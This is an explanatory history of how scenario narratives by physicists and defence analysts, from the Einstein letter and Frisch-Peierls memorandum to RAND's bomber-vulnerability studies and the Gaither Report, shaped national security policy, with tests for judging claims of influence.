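# How scenario narratives written by technologists have steered national security policy

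## What a scenario narrative is and how its influence can be shown

A scenario narrative is an account of a possible future that, unlike a plain forecast, has a plot in which something happens, somebody responds, and the situation then improves or worsens. It may be a memorandum, an essay, a war game or a short story. Since 1939, physicists, engineers, defence analysts and, more recently, AI researchers have written such accounts for governments or put them where officials would find them. Some appear to have influenced policy on nuclear weapons, computer security and AI. Historians and political scientists disagree about how much, because a policy change can follow a vivid story without being caused by it.

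Most of the writers in this history are technical insiders, people whose authority comes from working on a technology or in the organisations that build or study it. Insiders often know facts that officials do not, as nuclear physicists did in 1939. But knowing how a device works does not give them special knowledge of how foreign governments will react to it, and a scenario narrative usually needs both kinds of knowledge.

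The terms artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence recur in the recent cases. AGI is AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at that work.

The main forms are easiest to recognise from examples:

- A memorandum: in 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls explained to the British government how a uranium bomb might work and what a German one would mean.
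- An essay: in "Situational Awareness" (2024) Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a race to superintelligence that ends with the US government taking charge.
- A war game, in which people play the parties to an invented crisis and make decisions in turn, or a tabletop exercise, its discussion-only form: Dark Winter (2001) put American officials through a smallpox attack and, according to Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, exposed a lack of spare hospital capacity and conflicts between state and federal authorities.
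- A novel: Peter Singer and August Cole wrote *Ghost Fleet* (2015), about a future war with China, partly to help the United States win such a war.

### Where the word came from

In Italian commedia dell'arte, a "scenario" was the outline of an improvised play, and Hollywood later used the word for film scripts. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) repeats a well-known account of how it reached defence planning. Herman Kahn was writing hypothetical stories about nuclear war at RAND, a research organisation set up by the US Air Force, and the humorist Leo Rosten suggested calling them scenarios because "screenplay" did not sound dignified enough. Kahn is supposed to have liked that the word emphasised making a story or myth more than forecasting.

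The anecdote is second-hand, and soldiers used the word earlier. In the summer of 1944, Harvey DeWeerd, later a RAND analyst, was a major at the headquarters of Army Ground Forces when he heard a general ask for the "scenario" of a recent military event. DeWeerd knew the term only from radio and film and thought the general was joking, as he recalled in *Political-Military Scenarios* (DeWeerd, 1967). The usage spread slowly, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had no entry for it in their 1964 dictionary of military terms. Naval war gamers had long used "general situation", a Prussian term for the background that both sides know. The war-gaming site opanalytics.ca cites a 1966 report on gaming at the US Naval War College, whose author acknowledged that "scenario" was coming into use alongside the older term or in place of it.

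Kahn turned a loose usage of "scenario" into a method and brought it to a wide public. In Galison's reconstruction, *The Future of Scenarios*, Kahn reasoned that planners had no past thermonuclear wars to study and would have to invent some. Kahn (1967), in *The Use of Scenarios*, an extract from his book with Anthony Wiener, defined scenarios as attempts to describe "a hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged". He argued that writing one forces an analyst to deal with details that abstract discussion skips, and lets a reader take in military, political and personal factors together. He also admitted that scenarios may do "little or nothing" for the possibilities they leave out.

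Kahn denied that he was predicting anything, and professional planners have mostly taken the same view of their own scenarios. Spaniol and Rowland reviewed 77 published definitions and concluded that a scenario is a plausible story about outside events in the future that belongs to a set of deliberately different alternatives. Many of the narratives that became famous in national security are single stories without such alternatives, and their writers often believed them. Montgomery and Nelson point out that planners who have only one scenario are more likely to anchor on it, meaning that they never revise their first estimate of a danger. Laboratory research on persuasion gives further reason for concern.

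Stories of this kind are older than the use of "scenario" as a planning term. George Chesney, a British army officer, published "The Battle of Dorking", a story about a successful German invasion of England, in 1871, and officers in several countries wrote invasion stories before 1914.

### Four degrees of influence

People who call a text influential may mean very different things, and four degrees are worth keeping apart.

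- Attention: officials read it.
- Wording: they repeat its terms.
- Agenda: they take up its problem, for instance by holding a hearing or ordering a study.
- Decision: they act differently because of it.

Each degree of influence takes more evidence to establish than the one before. A president who mentions a novel in a meeting has certainly paid attention to it, but the novel may not have changed the budget. Much careless writing on the subject treats such attention as proof of an effect on policy.

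Scholars who study the use of research have a similar scale, devised by Jack Knott and Aaron Wildavsky. Its stages, in order, are transmission, cognition, reference, effort, influence and application. Landry and colleagues applied it to social science in *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* and found that the main barriers were at the first stage, getting research transmitted at all. Most scenario narratives probably fail there too, though thrillers and journal articles reach presidents by different routes.

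Wording can carry a framing, a choice of what a problem is an instance of, such as a race, a surprise attack or an accident, even though it seems the most trivial of the four degrees. An official who calls AI development a race has already accepted that there is a rival and a finishing line. In *The Wrath of Khong*, a study of early US military space policy, Slaughter (2024) applied a checklist that the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong had designed for historical analogies to three themes of science fiction: space as a frontier, nuclear apocalypse, and human spaceflight. She concluded that the fiction helped policymakers define their situation, find possible policies and judge what was morally right, but did not help them weigh the stakes or estimate the chances of success. If she is right, stories can shape what officials think they are dealing with, but officials have to work out the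 stakes and odds from other sources.

### Four tests of a causal claim

To say that a narrative changed a decision is to make a causal claim, and four questions will expose most of the weak ones.

1. Did the text reach the decision-maker before the decision?
2. Does a document of the time mention it?
3. Was the policy already under way?
4. Did other events push the same way?

Montgomery and Nelson report that President Bill Clinton increased US investment in biodefence after reading *The Cobra Event*, Richard Preston's 1997 novel about an attack on New York with an engineered virus. But a real attack had already pushed US policy in that direction before the book came out. A religious sect released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and in 1996 Congress voted for a programme to train city emergency crews for chemical and biological attacks. The novel may still have affected the size or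 timing of Clinton's increase, but it cannot have started American concern about biological terrorism.

Officials sometimes order scenarios themselves, which complicates the question about existing policy. In 1967, DeWeerd listed several uses of scenarios, including one he thought dangerous and objectionable, writing a scenario to make a particular weapon look good. In *A Contextual Approach to Scenario Construction*, DeWeerd (1973) wrote that the main deficiency of scenarios in defence research was that analysts usually wrote them for a crisis or war that the user had already chosen. Where that happened, a close match between the scenario and the policy is no evidence of influence, because the policy came first.

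Outside events can also prompt both the stories and the policy. *Real Politics, Imagined Futures* (Yadav, 2024) traces how geopolitics has shaped science fiction, and includes the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 as a case. The launch led to a larger American space programme and also widened the audience for science fiction. Someone who noticed only that both grew in the following years might conclude that the fiction had caused the programme to grow. Official alarm also created demand for stories after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Within a month, reports appeared that US intelligence specialists were secretly asking Hollywood writers and film-makers for terrorist scenarios.

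Large policies have several causes, so a text that pushed in the same direction as other events may still have determined when a policy was adopted or what form it took. But no document directly shows what officials would have done without the text. Carpenter (2016) observes in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* that scholars of international relations often assert a link between popular culture and policy but rarely examine it with observational data.

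### Kinds of evidence

The table ranks the available kinds of evidence, strongest first, by their value for showing that a narrative affected a decision.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Archives: letters, minutes and memoranda of the time | Who received a text, when, and what they did next | What they would have done without it |
| Declassified studies | What analysts told officials in secret, and on what assumptions | That officials accepted the advice |
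| Diaries and memoirs | That a reader thought a book, film or briefing mattered | That it mattered as much as the reader thought |
| Exercise records | What players chose in an invented crisis | What they would do in a real one, or whether the lessons lasted |
| Speeches, hearings and official reports | That officials adopted a term or took up a problem | Where they got it, or whether action followed |
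| Press reports, interviews and public statements | That a text had readers and started an argument | The private reasons for a decision |

This ranking is a rule of thumb. A diary entry from the same evening is better evidence than a memoir written twenty years later, whose author knows how things turned out, and a frank interview can be better evidence than bland minutes. If a defence ministry commissioned the story, the contract already proves that the ministry was interested, so the remaining question is whether anything happened afterwards. Experiments are outside the ranking because they can show that a detailed story tends to persuade people, but not that it persuaded a particular president.

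The AI cases depend heavily on the bottom two rows of the table because governments have not yet released their files. Evidence of influence in these cases may be weak only because the events are recent.

### The scenarios that nobody remembers

Historians write about scenarios that seem to have mattered, while the rest are filed away or thrown out. The famous cases therefore overstate how often scenarios influence policy. Suppose 200 scenarios reach a defence ministry over ten years and four affect a decision. If historians write about those four and one ignored scenario that came true, their readers would think that four in five scenarios influence governments, when the true figure is one in fifty.

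In 1940 Matthew Ridgway, then a US Army officer, wrote the opening for a war game in which Japan starts a war with a surprise air attack on the Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor. His fellow officers objected that this was too improbable to be a proper basis for a manoeuvre. The story is known because the attack took place the following year, and because Ridgway became a famous general and published his memoirs in 1956. Had he written about an attack that never came, he would have had little reason to mention it. Many scenarios that were both ignored and wrong are therefore missing from the record, which makes scenario writers seem more foresighted and more influential than they were.

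A second kind of selection occurs in what officials are willing to hear. AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, a summary of an article by the sociologist Carol Weiss, lists conditions under which research gets used: it arrives while decision-makers are wrestling with the issue, they can understand it, and it does not run counter to strong political interests. DeWeerd similarly warned scenario writers that their work would be acceptable to the extent that they could see the world as a top military decision-maker sees it, and that they should have few illusions about changing that view. A scenario that succeeds on those terms may have reached officials who already leaned toward its view. The best check is to compare it with similar texts that failed, such as other warnings on the same subject from the same years.

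### Being influential and being right

A scenario's influence and its accuracy need separate evidence, because neither implies the other. Ridgway's scenario was accurate and had no effect. *The Cobra Event* seems to have had some effect, although Montgomery and Nelson call its premise biologically implausible.

Defenders of the method have sometimes blurred the difference. DeWeerd argued that one mistake ruins the prediction of a single event, but that in a well-made scenario the credible elements make up for a weak one. That is reasonable for a training exercise, where the players need a workable setting that doesn't have to come true. It is wrong for a forecast, because a story comes true as told only if every step does, so each added step can only lower the odds. Ten independent steps, each 90 per cent likely, have about a 35 per cent chance of all happening.

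Warnings are harder to score than other forecasts, because officials who believe a warning may prevent the event. Andersson (2012) notes that Cold War futurists disagreed about whether prediction should be used to control certain futures or to protest against them. Those who predict in protest hope to be wrong. The stories written for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a burial site for nuclear weapons waste in New Mexico, are an especially pure example. Before the site could open, the US Department of Energy had to plan how to keep people from accidentally entering the waste over the next 10,000 years. Galison describes ten stories by one team of futurists, set between the year 2091 and the 13th millennium, in which people break into the site. Radiation escapes in all but one. The team wrote the stories to help the designers of warning monuments prevent the events they described.

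If nobody ever digs there, the monuments may have worked, or nobody may ever have wanted to dig, and the outcome looks the same in both cases. Let q be the chance that a disaster still happens when the danger is real and officials have acted. The probability of a quiet outcome is then 1 − q if the danger was real and 1 if it was imaginary. Better precautions bring q closer to zero, which brings the two probabilities closer together. After a fully effective response, the absence of disaster is therefore no evidence of whether the danger was real. Someone who made a bad forecast can exploit this by saying that the warning worked.

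Other evidence can sometimes settle the matter. A government that feared an enemy weapon may capture the enemy's laboratories and see how far the work had got. Researchers can also make comparisons with places that ignored the warning, or look for signs that the danger was growing before anyone acted. A response may also do harm that a simple score of the original warning would miss. Montgomery and Nelson give the example of nuclear planning around a surprise attack, which led governments to keep weapons on hair-trigger alert and so made an accidental launch more likely.

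## Archives: the memoranda behind the first atomic bomb projects

Governments have since opened many of the papers that physicists sent them about uranium between 1939 and 1945, so historians can often establish who received a document, on what day, and what happened next. Two documents are usually credited with prompting the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. One is a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic war, *The World Set Free*, initiated the letter. The other is the memorandum that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote for the British government in March 1940.

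### Szilard and "The World Set Free"

H. G. Wells wrote "The World Set Free" in 1913. In the story, scientists discover artificial radioactivity in 1933, industry switches to atomic energy, and atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities in a war in 1956. The survivors then set up a world government. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read the book in Berlin in 1932.

In *Reminiscences*, based on taped interviews that his widow helped to edit, Szilard (1968) recalled that the novel impressed him greatly but that he "didn't regard it as anything but fiction". By his account, he began thinking about atomic energy in September 1933, after a newspaper reported that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed its industrial use as moonshine. While crossing a London street, he realised that if one neutron could split a nucleus and release two more, the process could multiply in a nuclear chain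 reaction. Popular accounts often trace his interest to the novel instead. The Nuclear Museum, for example, states that it "triggered a fascination with atomic energy".

Reading Wells influenced what Szilard did with the idea of a chain reaction. In the spring of 1934 he applied for a patent on it, and he later assigned the patent to the British Admiralty because that was the only way to keep it secret. He said he knew what a chain reaction would mean "because I had read H. G. Wells". When he learned in January 1939 that German chemists had split uranium, Wells's predictions, he said, "appeared suddenly real to me".

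The patent records confirm the secrecy, but the link to Wells rests on what Szilard recalled many years later. In a 1957 letter he gave a plainer reason for the secrecy, that a chain reaction could set off violent explosions. The novel probably helped him imagine the consequences of a discovery he made by other means, and it influenced government only through him.

### The Einstein letter

Physicists disagreed from the start about how to treat an uncertain danger. Early in 1939 Enrico Fermi, who worked with Szilard at Columbia University, put the chance of a chain reaction in uranium at about 10 per cent and wanted to play it down. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard also thought the cautious course was to assume the worst.

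By July, Szilard's calculations suggested that a mixture of uranium and graphite might sustain a chain reaction. He and the physicist Eugene Wigner worried that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. Einstein knew the Belgian queen, so they first thought of asking him to write to Belgium. The economist Alexander Sachs told Szilard to go to the White House instead and offered to deliver a letter himself. Szilard drafted a short version and a long one, and Einstein signed the long one, dated 2 August 1939.

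Besides raising the possibility of a bomb, Einstein and Szilard pointed out that the United States lacked good uranium ore, and proposed that Roosevelt appoint someone to deal with the physicists. They also hinted at a need for money, according to the Library of Congress (2020), and warned that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czech mines. Their letter is thin as a scenario narrative because it describes a rival and a danger, but not what either country would do once it had a bomb.

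War broke out in September and delayed the delivery until 11 October. Sachs insisted on reading the material aloud because he thought public men were "punch-drunk with printer's ink" (quoted by the Nuclear Museum). Eight days later, Roosevelt wrote in *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein* (1939) that he had convened a board to investigate. The board met on 21 October.

At that meeting an army colonel told the physicists that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that morale won wars anyway. Wigner answered that, if so, perhaps the army's budget could be cut. The colonel promised them their money, which came to $6,000, mostly for graphite. According to the official wartime history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the committee's report of 1 November named both atomic power and an atomic bomb as possibilities.

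Very little followed. Szilard recalled that nobody in the United States ran an experiment aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940. In February 1940 he let the government know through Einstein that he would publish his graphite calculations unless it acted, which led to another meeting. In June the chairman gathered a technical advisory group and told its members that he would dissolve it the same day. He feared a congressional investigation if the government spent half a million dollars on the advice of recent immigrants and the work failed. Columbia did not receive a contract, for $40,000, until November 1940, more than a year after Sachs had seen the president.

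### The Frisch-Peierls memorandum as a scenario

Britain classed Frisch and Peierls, both refugees, as enemy aliens, but they could work on nuclear physics at Birmingham because officials considered it less sensitive than radar. They wrote their memorandum in two parts, a short one in plain language for officials and a technical one with the calculations.

The plain-language part of *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940) describes a bomb's use and its consequences. The bomb would contain two pieces of uranium-235, the rare light form of uranium, and would explode when a mechanism brought them together. Frisch and Peierls expected the force of 1,000 tons of dynamite, enough to destroy the centre of a big city. They also expected wind to carry radioactive material for miles and people entering the area days later to die. They described detection squads, travelling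 in sealed cars or aircraft armoured with lead, that would measure the radiation and keep people out of the danger zone.

The Frisch–Peierls memorandum warned that Germany might already be developing the bomb, since all the relevant theory was in print. But it also considered it "quite possible that nobody in Germany has yet realized" that separating uranium isotopes would make a bomb feasible, so it urged the British to keep the idea secret. It named the German chemist most likely to run a separation plant and suggested that his whereabouts might give a clue to whether Germany was working on a bomb.

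In their 1940 memorandum, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls argued that no shelter would protect a population on a large scale, so the most effective reply to a German bomb was "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". Separating the uranium would take months at best, so it would be too late to start once Germany had the weapon. They thought the likely civilian deaths might make the bomb unsuitable for British use, but they urged an immediate start even if Britain never meant to attack with it.

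This is an early statement of nuclear deterrence, and Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, reads it as anticipating mutually assured destruction. That reading is generous, because Frisch and Peierls gave deterrence one sentence and did not discuss how two nuclear-armed states would behave in a crisis or whether they would keep building more weapons.

### An estimate 77 times too small

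In a small lump of uranium-235, a chain reaction dies out because too many neutrons escape through the surface. The critical mass is the amount at which fission just replaces the neutrons that escape. It depends heavily on the fission cross-section, the effective target area that a nucleus presents to a neutron. Nobody had yet measured this directly for fast neutrons in pure uranium-235, so Frisch and Peierls assumed a value of 10⁻²³ square centimetres (10 barns). They also assumed a metal density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre.

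1. A cubic centimetre holds 15 × 6.02 × 10²³ ÷ 235, or about 3.8 × 10²² atoms.
2. A neutron travels on average 1 ÷ (3.8 × 10²² × 10⁻²³), or about 2.6 cm, before it causes a fission.
3. With 2.3 neutrons from each fission and no scattering, the critical radius is 0.8 times that distance, about 2.1 cm.
4. A sphere of that radius weighs (4/3)π × 2.1³ × 15, or about 580 grams. They gave 600 grams, and told officials "about one pound".

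The modern value for a bare sphere is 46 kg, often rounded to 50. The main mistake was the cross-section, which Mark Chadwick puts at about 1.2 barns in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021). At that value, a neutron travels about 17 cm through uranium-235 before it causes a fission. Because mass rises with the cube of the radius, an error in that distance produces a much larger error in the mass. With the modern cross-section and density, the same four steps give roughly 190 kg. The true figure is lower mainly because uranium also scatters neutrons, which keeps more of them inside the metal, and because each fission releases slightly more neutrons than Frisch and Peierls assumed.

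Frisch and Peierls's low estimate of the critical mass made the bomb look like a job for one factory. They imagined a plant of about 100,000 separating tubes that would produce 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. At that rate, the material for the 1 kg bomb they suggested would take ten days to produce, while a bare critical mass of 46 kg would take 460 days. They did warn that the critical size was their one real uncertainty, and that a larger value would make construction harder.

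British physicists soon saw that the figure was too low. James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, knew of an American measurement that implied a far smaller cross-section. He suspected that the American value was too small and started experiments at Liverpool to settle the question. Mark Chadwick's history gives the later estimates, all for a bare sphere.

| Date | Source of the estimate | Critical mass of uranium-235 |
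|---|---|---|
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | 0.6 kg |
| Summer 1941 | British MAUD Committee | 9 kg (most likely) to 43 kg (pessimistic) |
| November 1941 | US National Academy of Sciences | 2 to 100 kg |
| Early 1943 | Los Alamos laboratory | about 60 kg |
| Today | Computer simulation | 46 kg |

The error therefore helped to open the inquiry, but the officials who committed large sums in 1941 had better numbers. No one can know whether Britain would have taken up a 46 kg proposal in March 1940. The German case suggests that a usable estimate was not enough. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) cites an anonymous 1942 report that gave the German army a figure of 10 to 100 kg, close to the American range of a few months earlier, but Germany did not build the factories. Heisenberg, its leading physicist, gave figures on different occasions ranging from ten kilograms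 to several tons. He doubted the news of Hiroshima because he could not believe that the Americans had obtained two tons of uranium-235.

### From the MAUD report to Roosevelt

Marcus Oliphant, head of physics at Birmingham, passed the Frisch–Peierls memorandum to Henry Tizard, who ran the government's committee on the science of air warfare. Tizard asked the physicist George Thomson to convene a group to look into it. The group became the MAUD Committee. Frisch and Peierls could not be members because they were refugees, so Thomson made them consultants.

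The MAUD Committee (1941) reported in July that its members had begun "with more skepticism than belief" but had come to think that a bomb with 25 lb of active material would equal 1,800 tons of TNT. They estimated that a plant making three bombs a month would cost about £5 million, and they expected the first material by the end of 1943. They compared the likely damage to the 1917 explosion of a munitions ship at Halifax, Nova Scotia, which flattened almost everything within three-quarters of a mile. They called the scheme "practicable and likely to lead to decisive results in the war".

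Washington had nothing so definite. In May, the physicist Arthur Compton had written in *Report of the Uranium Committee* that fission was unlikely to have military importance in less than two years, and most American work concerned power. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed Roosevelt's wartime research, had just read a second disappointing American study when a draft of the British report reached him. The US Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* attributes the British report's effect to its plan for an actual bomb and the standing of the scientists behind it. James Conant, Bush's deputy, had wanted to shelve uranium for the rest of the war, but by September he was telling colleagues that "we must do it first" (Nuclear Museum, 2014).

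Bush described the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, the president told him to find out quickly whether a bomb could be built and what it would cost, but not to begin production without asking again. Compton's committee confirmed the main British conclusions on 6 November and estimated that separating enough uranium would cost $50 million to $100 million. Roosevelt returned the papers with a handwritten "OK" on 19 January 1942, six weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

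Some historians place the turning point earlier. *Between Pacifism and Nuclear Energy (1930-1955)* (2007) quotes Stanley Goldberg's view that Bush made the decision in April 1941, before the MAUD report existed. Bush may well have leaned that way by then, but the limits Roosevelt set in October are hard to reconcile with a decision already made. Conant later named another influence besides the British, the physicist Ernest Lawrence's proposal to make bombs from plutonium. The MAUD report was probably the largest single cause of the change, though other causes contributed.

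### The two documents compared

The four tests of a causal claim give a mixed result.

| Test | Einstein letter | Frisch-Peierls memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Did it arrive before the decision? | Yes. Sachs presented it to Roosevelt before the uranium committee existed. | Yes. Tizard had it before he asked Thomson to form a committee. |
| Does a document of the time mention it? | Yes. Roosevelt thanked Einstein for it in writing. | Less directly. The MAUD report contains the same bomb design, and historians have traced the route to Tizard. |
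| Was the policy already under way? | No. Fermi had briefed the navy, which declined to pay for research. | Partly. British work had begun in 1939, with little confidence. |
| Did other events push the same way? | Yes, the outbreak of war. | Yes, the war and, in Washington, the plutonium proposal. |

Einstein's letter has a better-documented path to a head of government, which may be one reason for its fame. According to the US National Archives' entry for *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt* (1939), people credit it with launching what became the Manhattan Project. But the letter brought attention, a place on the agenda and $6,000, while Frisch and Peierls's calculation led to a committee that designed a bomb, estimated the cost of the factory and gave Bush a case to take to the president.

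Szilard, who had good reason to defend the letter, agreed that the British findings mattered more. He recalled that secrecy rules had kept American physicists from pooling what they knew, so none of them could tell the government that a bomb needed only a practicable amount of uranium-235. The American work stayed a low priority until "the British colleagues" made that case. The letter may still have helped by leading to an official body that could receive the British findings, though Bush had reorganised it by then.

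### The Franck Report

By the spring of 1945 Germany was nearly beaten, and Szilard began to wonder what the project was now for. He took his worries to James Byrnes, soon to be Truman's secretary of state. Byrnes replied that Congress would want to see something for the $2 billion already spent, and that a display of American power might make the Soviet Union more manageable. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, had also told Byrnes that there was no uranium in Russia.

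The visit angered the army, and Compton, who ran the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, set up a committee under the physicist James Franck to organize such concerns. Its *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (11 June 1945), usually called the Franck Report, predicted that the bomb could not stay an American secret for "more than a few years" and that, without international control, a nuclear arms race was "certain to ensue" once the world learned of the weapon. It added that the United States would be badly placed in such a race because its people and industry were packed into a few large cities.

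The Franck Report opposed a surprise attack on Japan because other countries would then not trust the United States to help abolish the weapon. It proposed instead a demonstration before representatives of the United Nations, "on the desert or a barren island" (reprinted in Arms Control Wonk, 2011). It left open a later attack if Japan refused an ultimatum and both the United Nations and the American public approved.

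Accounts differ on whether Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, ever read the Franck Report. According to *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016), Compton sent it to him on 12 June and Stimson asked his Scientific Panel for an opinion. The Nuclear Museum says that Franck went to Washington that day, that an aide falsely told him Stimson was away, and that Compton attached a critical covering note. On 16 June the panel, which included Compton and Lawrence, wrote in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* that it could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". The Interim Committee, which advised Stimson on the bomb, agreed on 21 June.

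Franck's committee considered how the bomb would affect relations among the great powers over many years, while the panel judged a demonstration by whether it would make Japan surrender. The Chicago scientists also argued against a policy already underway, since a group under Groves was choosing targets, and their case offered nothing to an official who wanted the war over that summer.

### The German bomb and the arms race

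Both the Einstein letter and the Frisch-Peierls memorandum framed the problem as a possible race with Germany. That fear was reasonable in 1940, since German chemists had discovered fission and, from that spring, a large part of a leading Berlin institute worked on uranium. But it turned out to be wrong, as German physicists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, let alone a bomb. The Allied project was secret, so it cannot have deterred them. Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail he "would have never lifted a finger", as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* quotes him. By the time Germany was defeated, the programme had its own momentum and continued.

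The arms race came much as Franck's committee had predicted. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, and Groves's confidence about Russian uranium proved misplaced. The committee was less accurate about what would start the race, because the Soviet Union took an interest in the bomb before the United States had exploded one. According to the Department of Energy's history, Soviet intelligence probably first learned of the bomb programme in 1941 from internal British discussions of the MAUD report. It is therefore doubtful that a demonstration on a barren island would have prevented the race, though it might have made an agreement on international control easier to reach.

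## Declassified studies: surprise attack and the missile gap

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, American planners had to consider a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, and the Air Force paid RAND to do much of the analysis. The scenarios that most influenced Washington began with a surprise Soviet attack on American bombers still on the ground. Officials kept these studies secret for years, and the public heard of them mainly through leaks. Since the studies were declassified, historians have been able to examine the analysts' assumptions and compare their forecasts with the forces the Soviet Union built.

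### Wohlstetter's study of bomber bases

In the early 1950s, Strategic Air Command (SAC), which flew the Air Force's nuclear bombers, planned to keep most of its aircraft at 30 bases in the United States and move them overseas once a war began. Its main bomber, the B-47, had a combat radius of about 1,750 nautical miles, and the American bases were at least 3,300 from the Soviet industrial heartland. In 1951 the Air Staff asked RAND for help with its bases. Albert Wohlstetter, a logician by training, led the study and asked what each basing arrangement would cost and how many bombers could still fly after a Soviet attack.

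*Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), often called R-266, describes a hypothetical Soviet attack in 1956. Soviet bombers come in one mass raid at high altitude and aim 120 atomic bombs at Strategic Air Command. Many of the American bases are too near the edge of the radar network to get useful warning, and the raid destroys 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers. With adequate warning, crews fly the aircraft away and losses fall below 20 per cent. The surviving wings then move overseas, mostly to bases within 100 miles of the sea. Warning there is too short for another evacuation, and a few more bombs destroy most of the surviving aircraft.

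The study compared four ways of reaching Soviet targets and preferred one in which bombers flew from the United States and landed overseas only to refuel, for two or three hours at the more exposed stops. Refuelling entirely in the air would also have kept the bombers out of reach, but the extra tankers SAC needed would have more than tripled the cost of a campaign against Soviet industry. For bases in the United States, Wohlstetter and his colleagues wanted better radar and an automatic order to evacuate when unidentified aircraft appeared on it. In one comparison of overseas bases, protection raised the cost of each bomber bought by 30 per cent but cut the cost of each bomber that survived by 35 per cent.

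The Air Force did move in this direction, making more use of overseas bases as refuelling stops. By 1960 SAC kept about a third of its bombers ready to take off within 15 minutes. In the U.S. Air Force's *Vulnerability of SAC Bombers in Early 1960's* (1959), the Air Force Council listed measures already under way, including ground alert, dispersal, hardened command centres and tests of keeping some bombers in the air at all times.

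It is harder to say how much of this came from the study. According to a later RAND report, the Air Force chief of staff, General Hoyt Vandenberg, asked for faster work in 1952, and the analysts briefed the Air Staff and several commands on the results. This shows that senior officers paid attention to the study. But Wohlstetter and colleagues also wrote that the existing base programme had many elements of their preferred system and was "moving even closer" to it, and SAC already had an evacuation plan for them to improve.

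Bruce Smith's 1966 history of RAND presents the study as a model of how civilian analysts can change military policy. Fred Kaplan was more sceptical in *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983). He reported that SAC's commander, Curtis LeMay, told a visiting adviser in 1957 that if he saw Soviet bombers gathering he would destroy them before they took off. Given that plan, LeMay had little use for a scenario in which SAC waited to be attacked. The study probably gave the Air Staff better arguments for a change that had already begun, and sped it up.

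### "The Delicate Balance of Terror"

In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) warned that the measures they had recommended for the 1950s in the earlier bomber study would be "entirely ineffective" against a new weapon, an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) that arrived with almost no warning.

Wohlstetter took the argument to the public after a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations in May 1958. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958), a RAND paper that *Foreign Affairs* published in shorter form in January 1959, attacked the common belief that two nuclear powers would automatically deter each other. It argued that deterrence depends on the force left after an enemy has struck first. To retaliate, a force must be affordable to keep ready in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order, reach enemy territory, get through the defences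 and destroy its targets. If four-fifths of the remaining force got through each of the last five stages, only about a third of the original force would complete the mission.

Wohlstetter said that comparing the two sides' missile totals missed the point. Kaplan thought Wohlstetter was closer to the people making such comparisons than he admitted, since he used the same pessimistic intelligence figures and also believed Soviet leaders would exploit any advantage. In a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Kaplan explains that after 1958 RAND received its estimates only from the Air Force, whose figures were higher than other agencies'. RAND's analysts thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against a Soviet force of 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500, but they didn't know that some agencies expected only 50.

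Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a February 1959 response to Wohlstetter's article, agreed with its basic thesis and concluded that American strength had to be "overwhelming". Wohlstetter, however, had argued mainly for protecting the force, which does not necessarily require a bigger one.

### The Gaither Report

In April 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower's National Security Council commissioned a study of civil defence, including fallout shelters. Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who chaired RAND's board, organised a panel of scientists, businessmen and former officials. The panel extended the study to the whole nuclear balance. More than ninety people took part, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The panel delivered its report on 7 November 1957, five weeks after the launch of Sputnik.

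Its text, which Congress printed in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976), contains a timetable that divides the future into four periods.

| Period | What the panel expected |
|---|---|
| 1957 to 1959 or early 1960 | A surprise attack by either side could almost disarm the other's bombers |
| 1959 or early 1960 to 1961–62 | The Soviet Union has ICBMs first, and SAC "could be completely vulnerable" |
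| 1961–62 to 1970–75 | Both sides have many missiles, and an attack could be decisive against a country without fallout shelters |
| After 1970–75 | Attack and defence race each other in an "extremely unstable equilibrium" |

To get through the dangerous second period, the panel wanted SAC to implement its alert plan immediately and the government to raise the planned initial force of ICBMs from 80 to 600. The most urgent measures would cost $19 billion over five years, and the whole programme, including shelters, would cost $44 billion. The annual defence budget was then $38 billion.

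*The Washington Post* published most of the recommendations in December. When the National Security Council discussed releasing the report in January 1958, Vice President Richard Nixon thought the recommendations would cause no particular problem. The timetable was the part of the report closest to a story, and he most wanted to keep it secret because he worried about its effect on allies and other countries.

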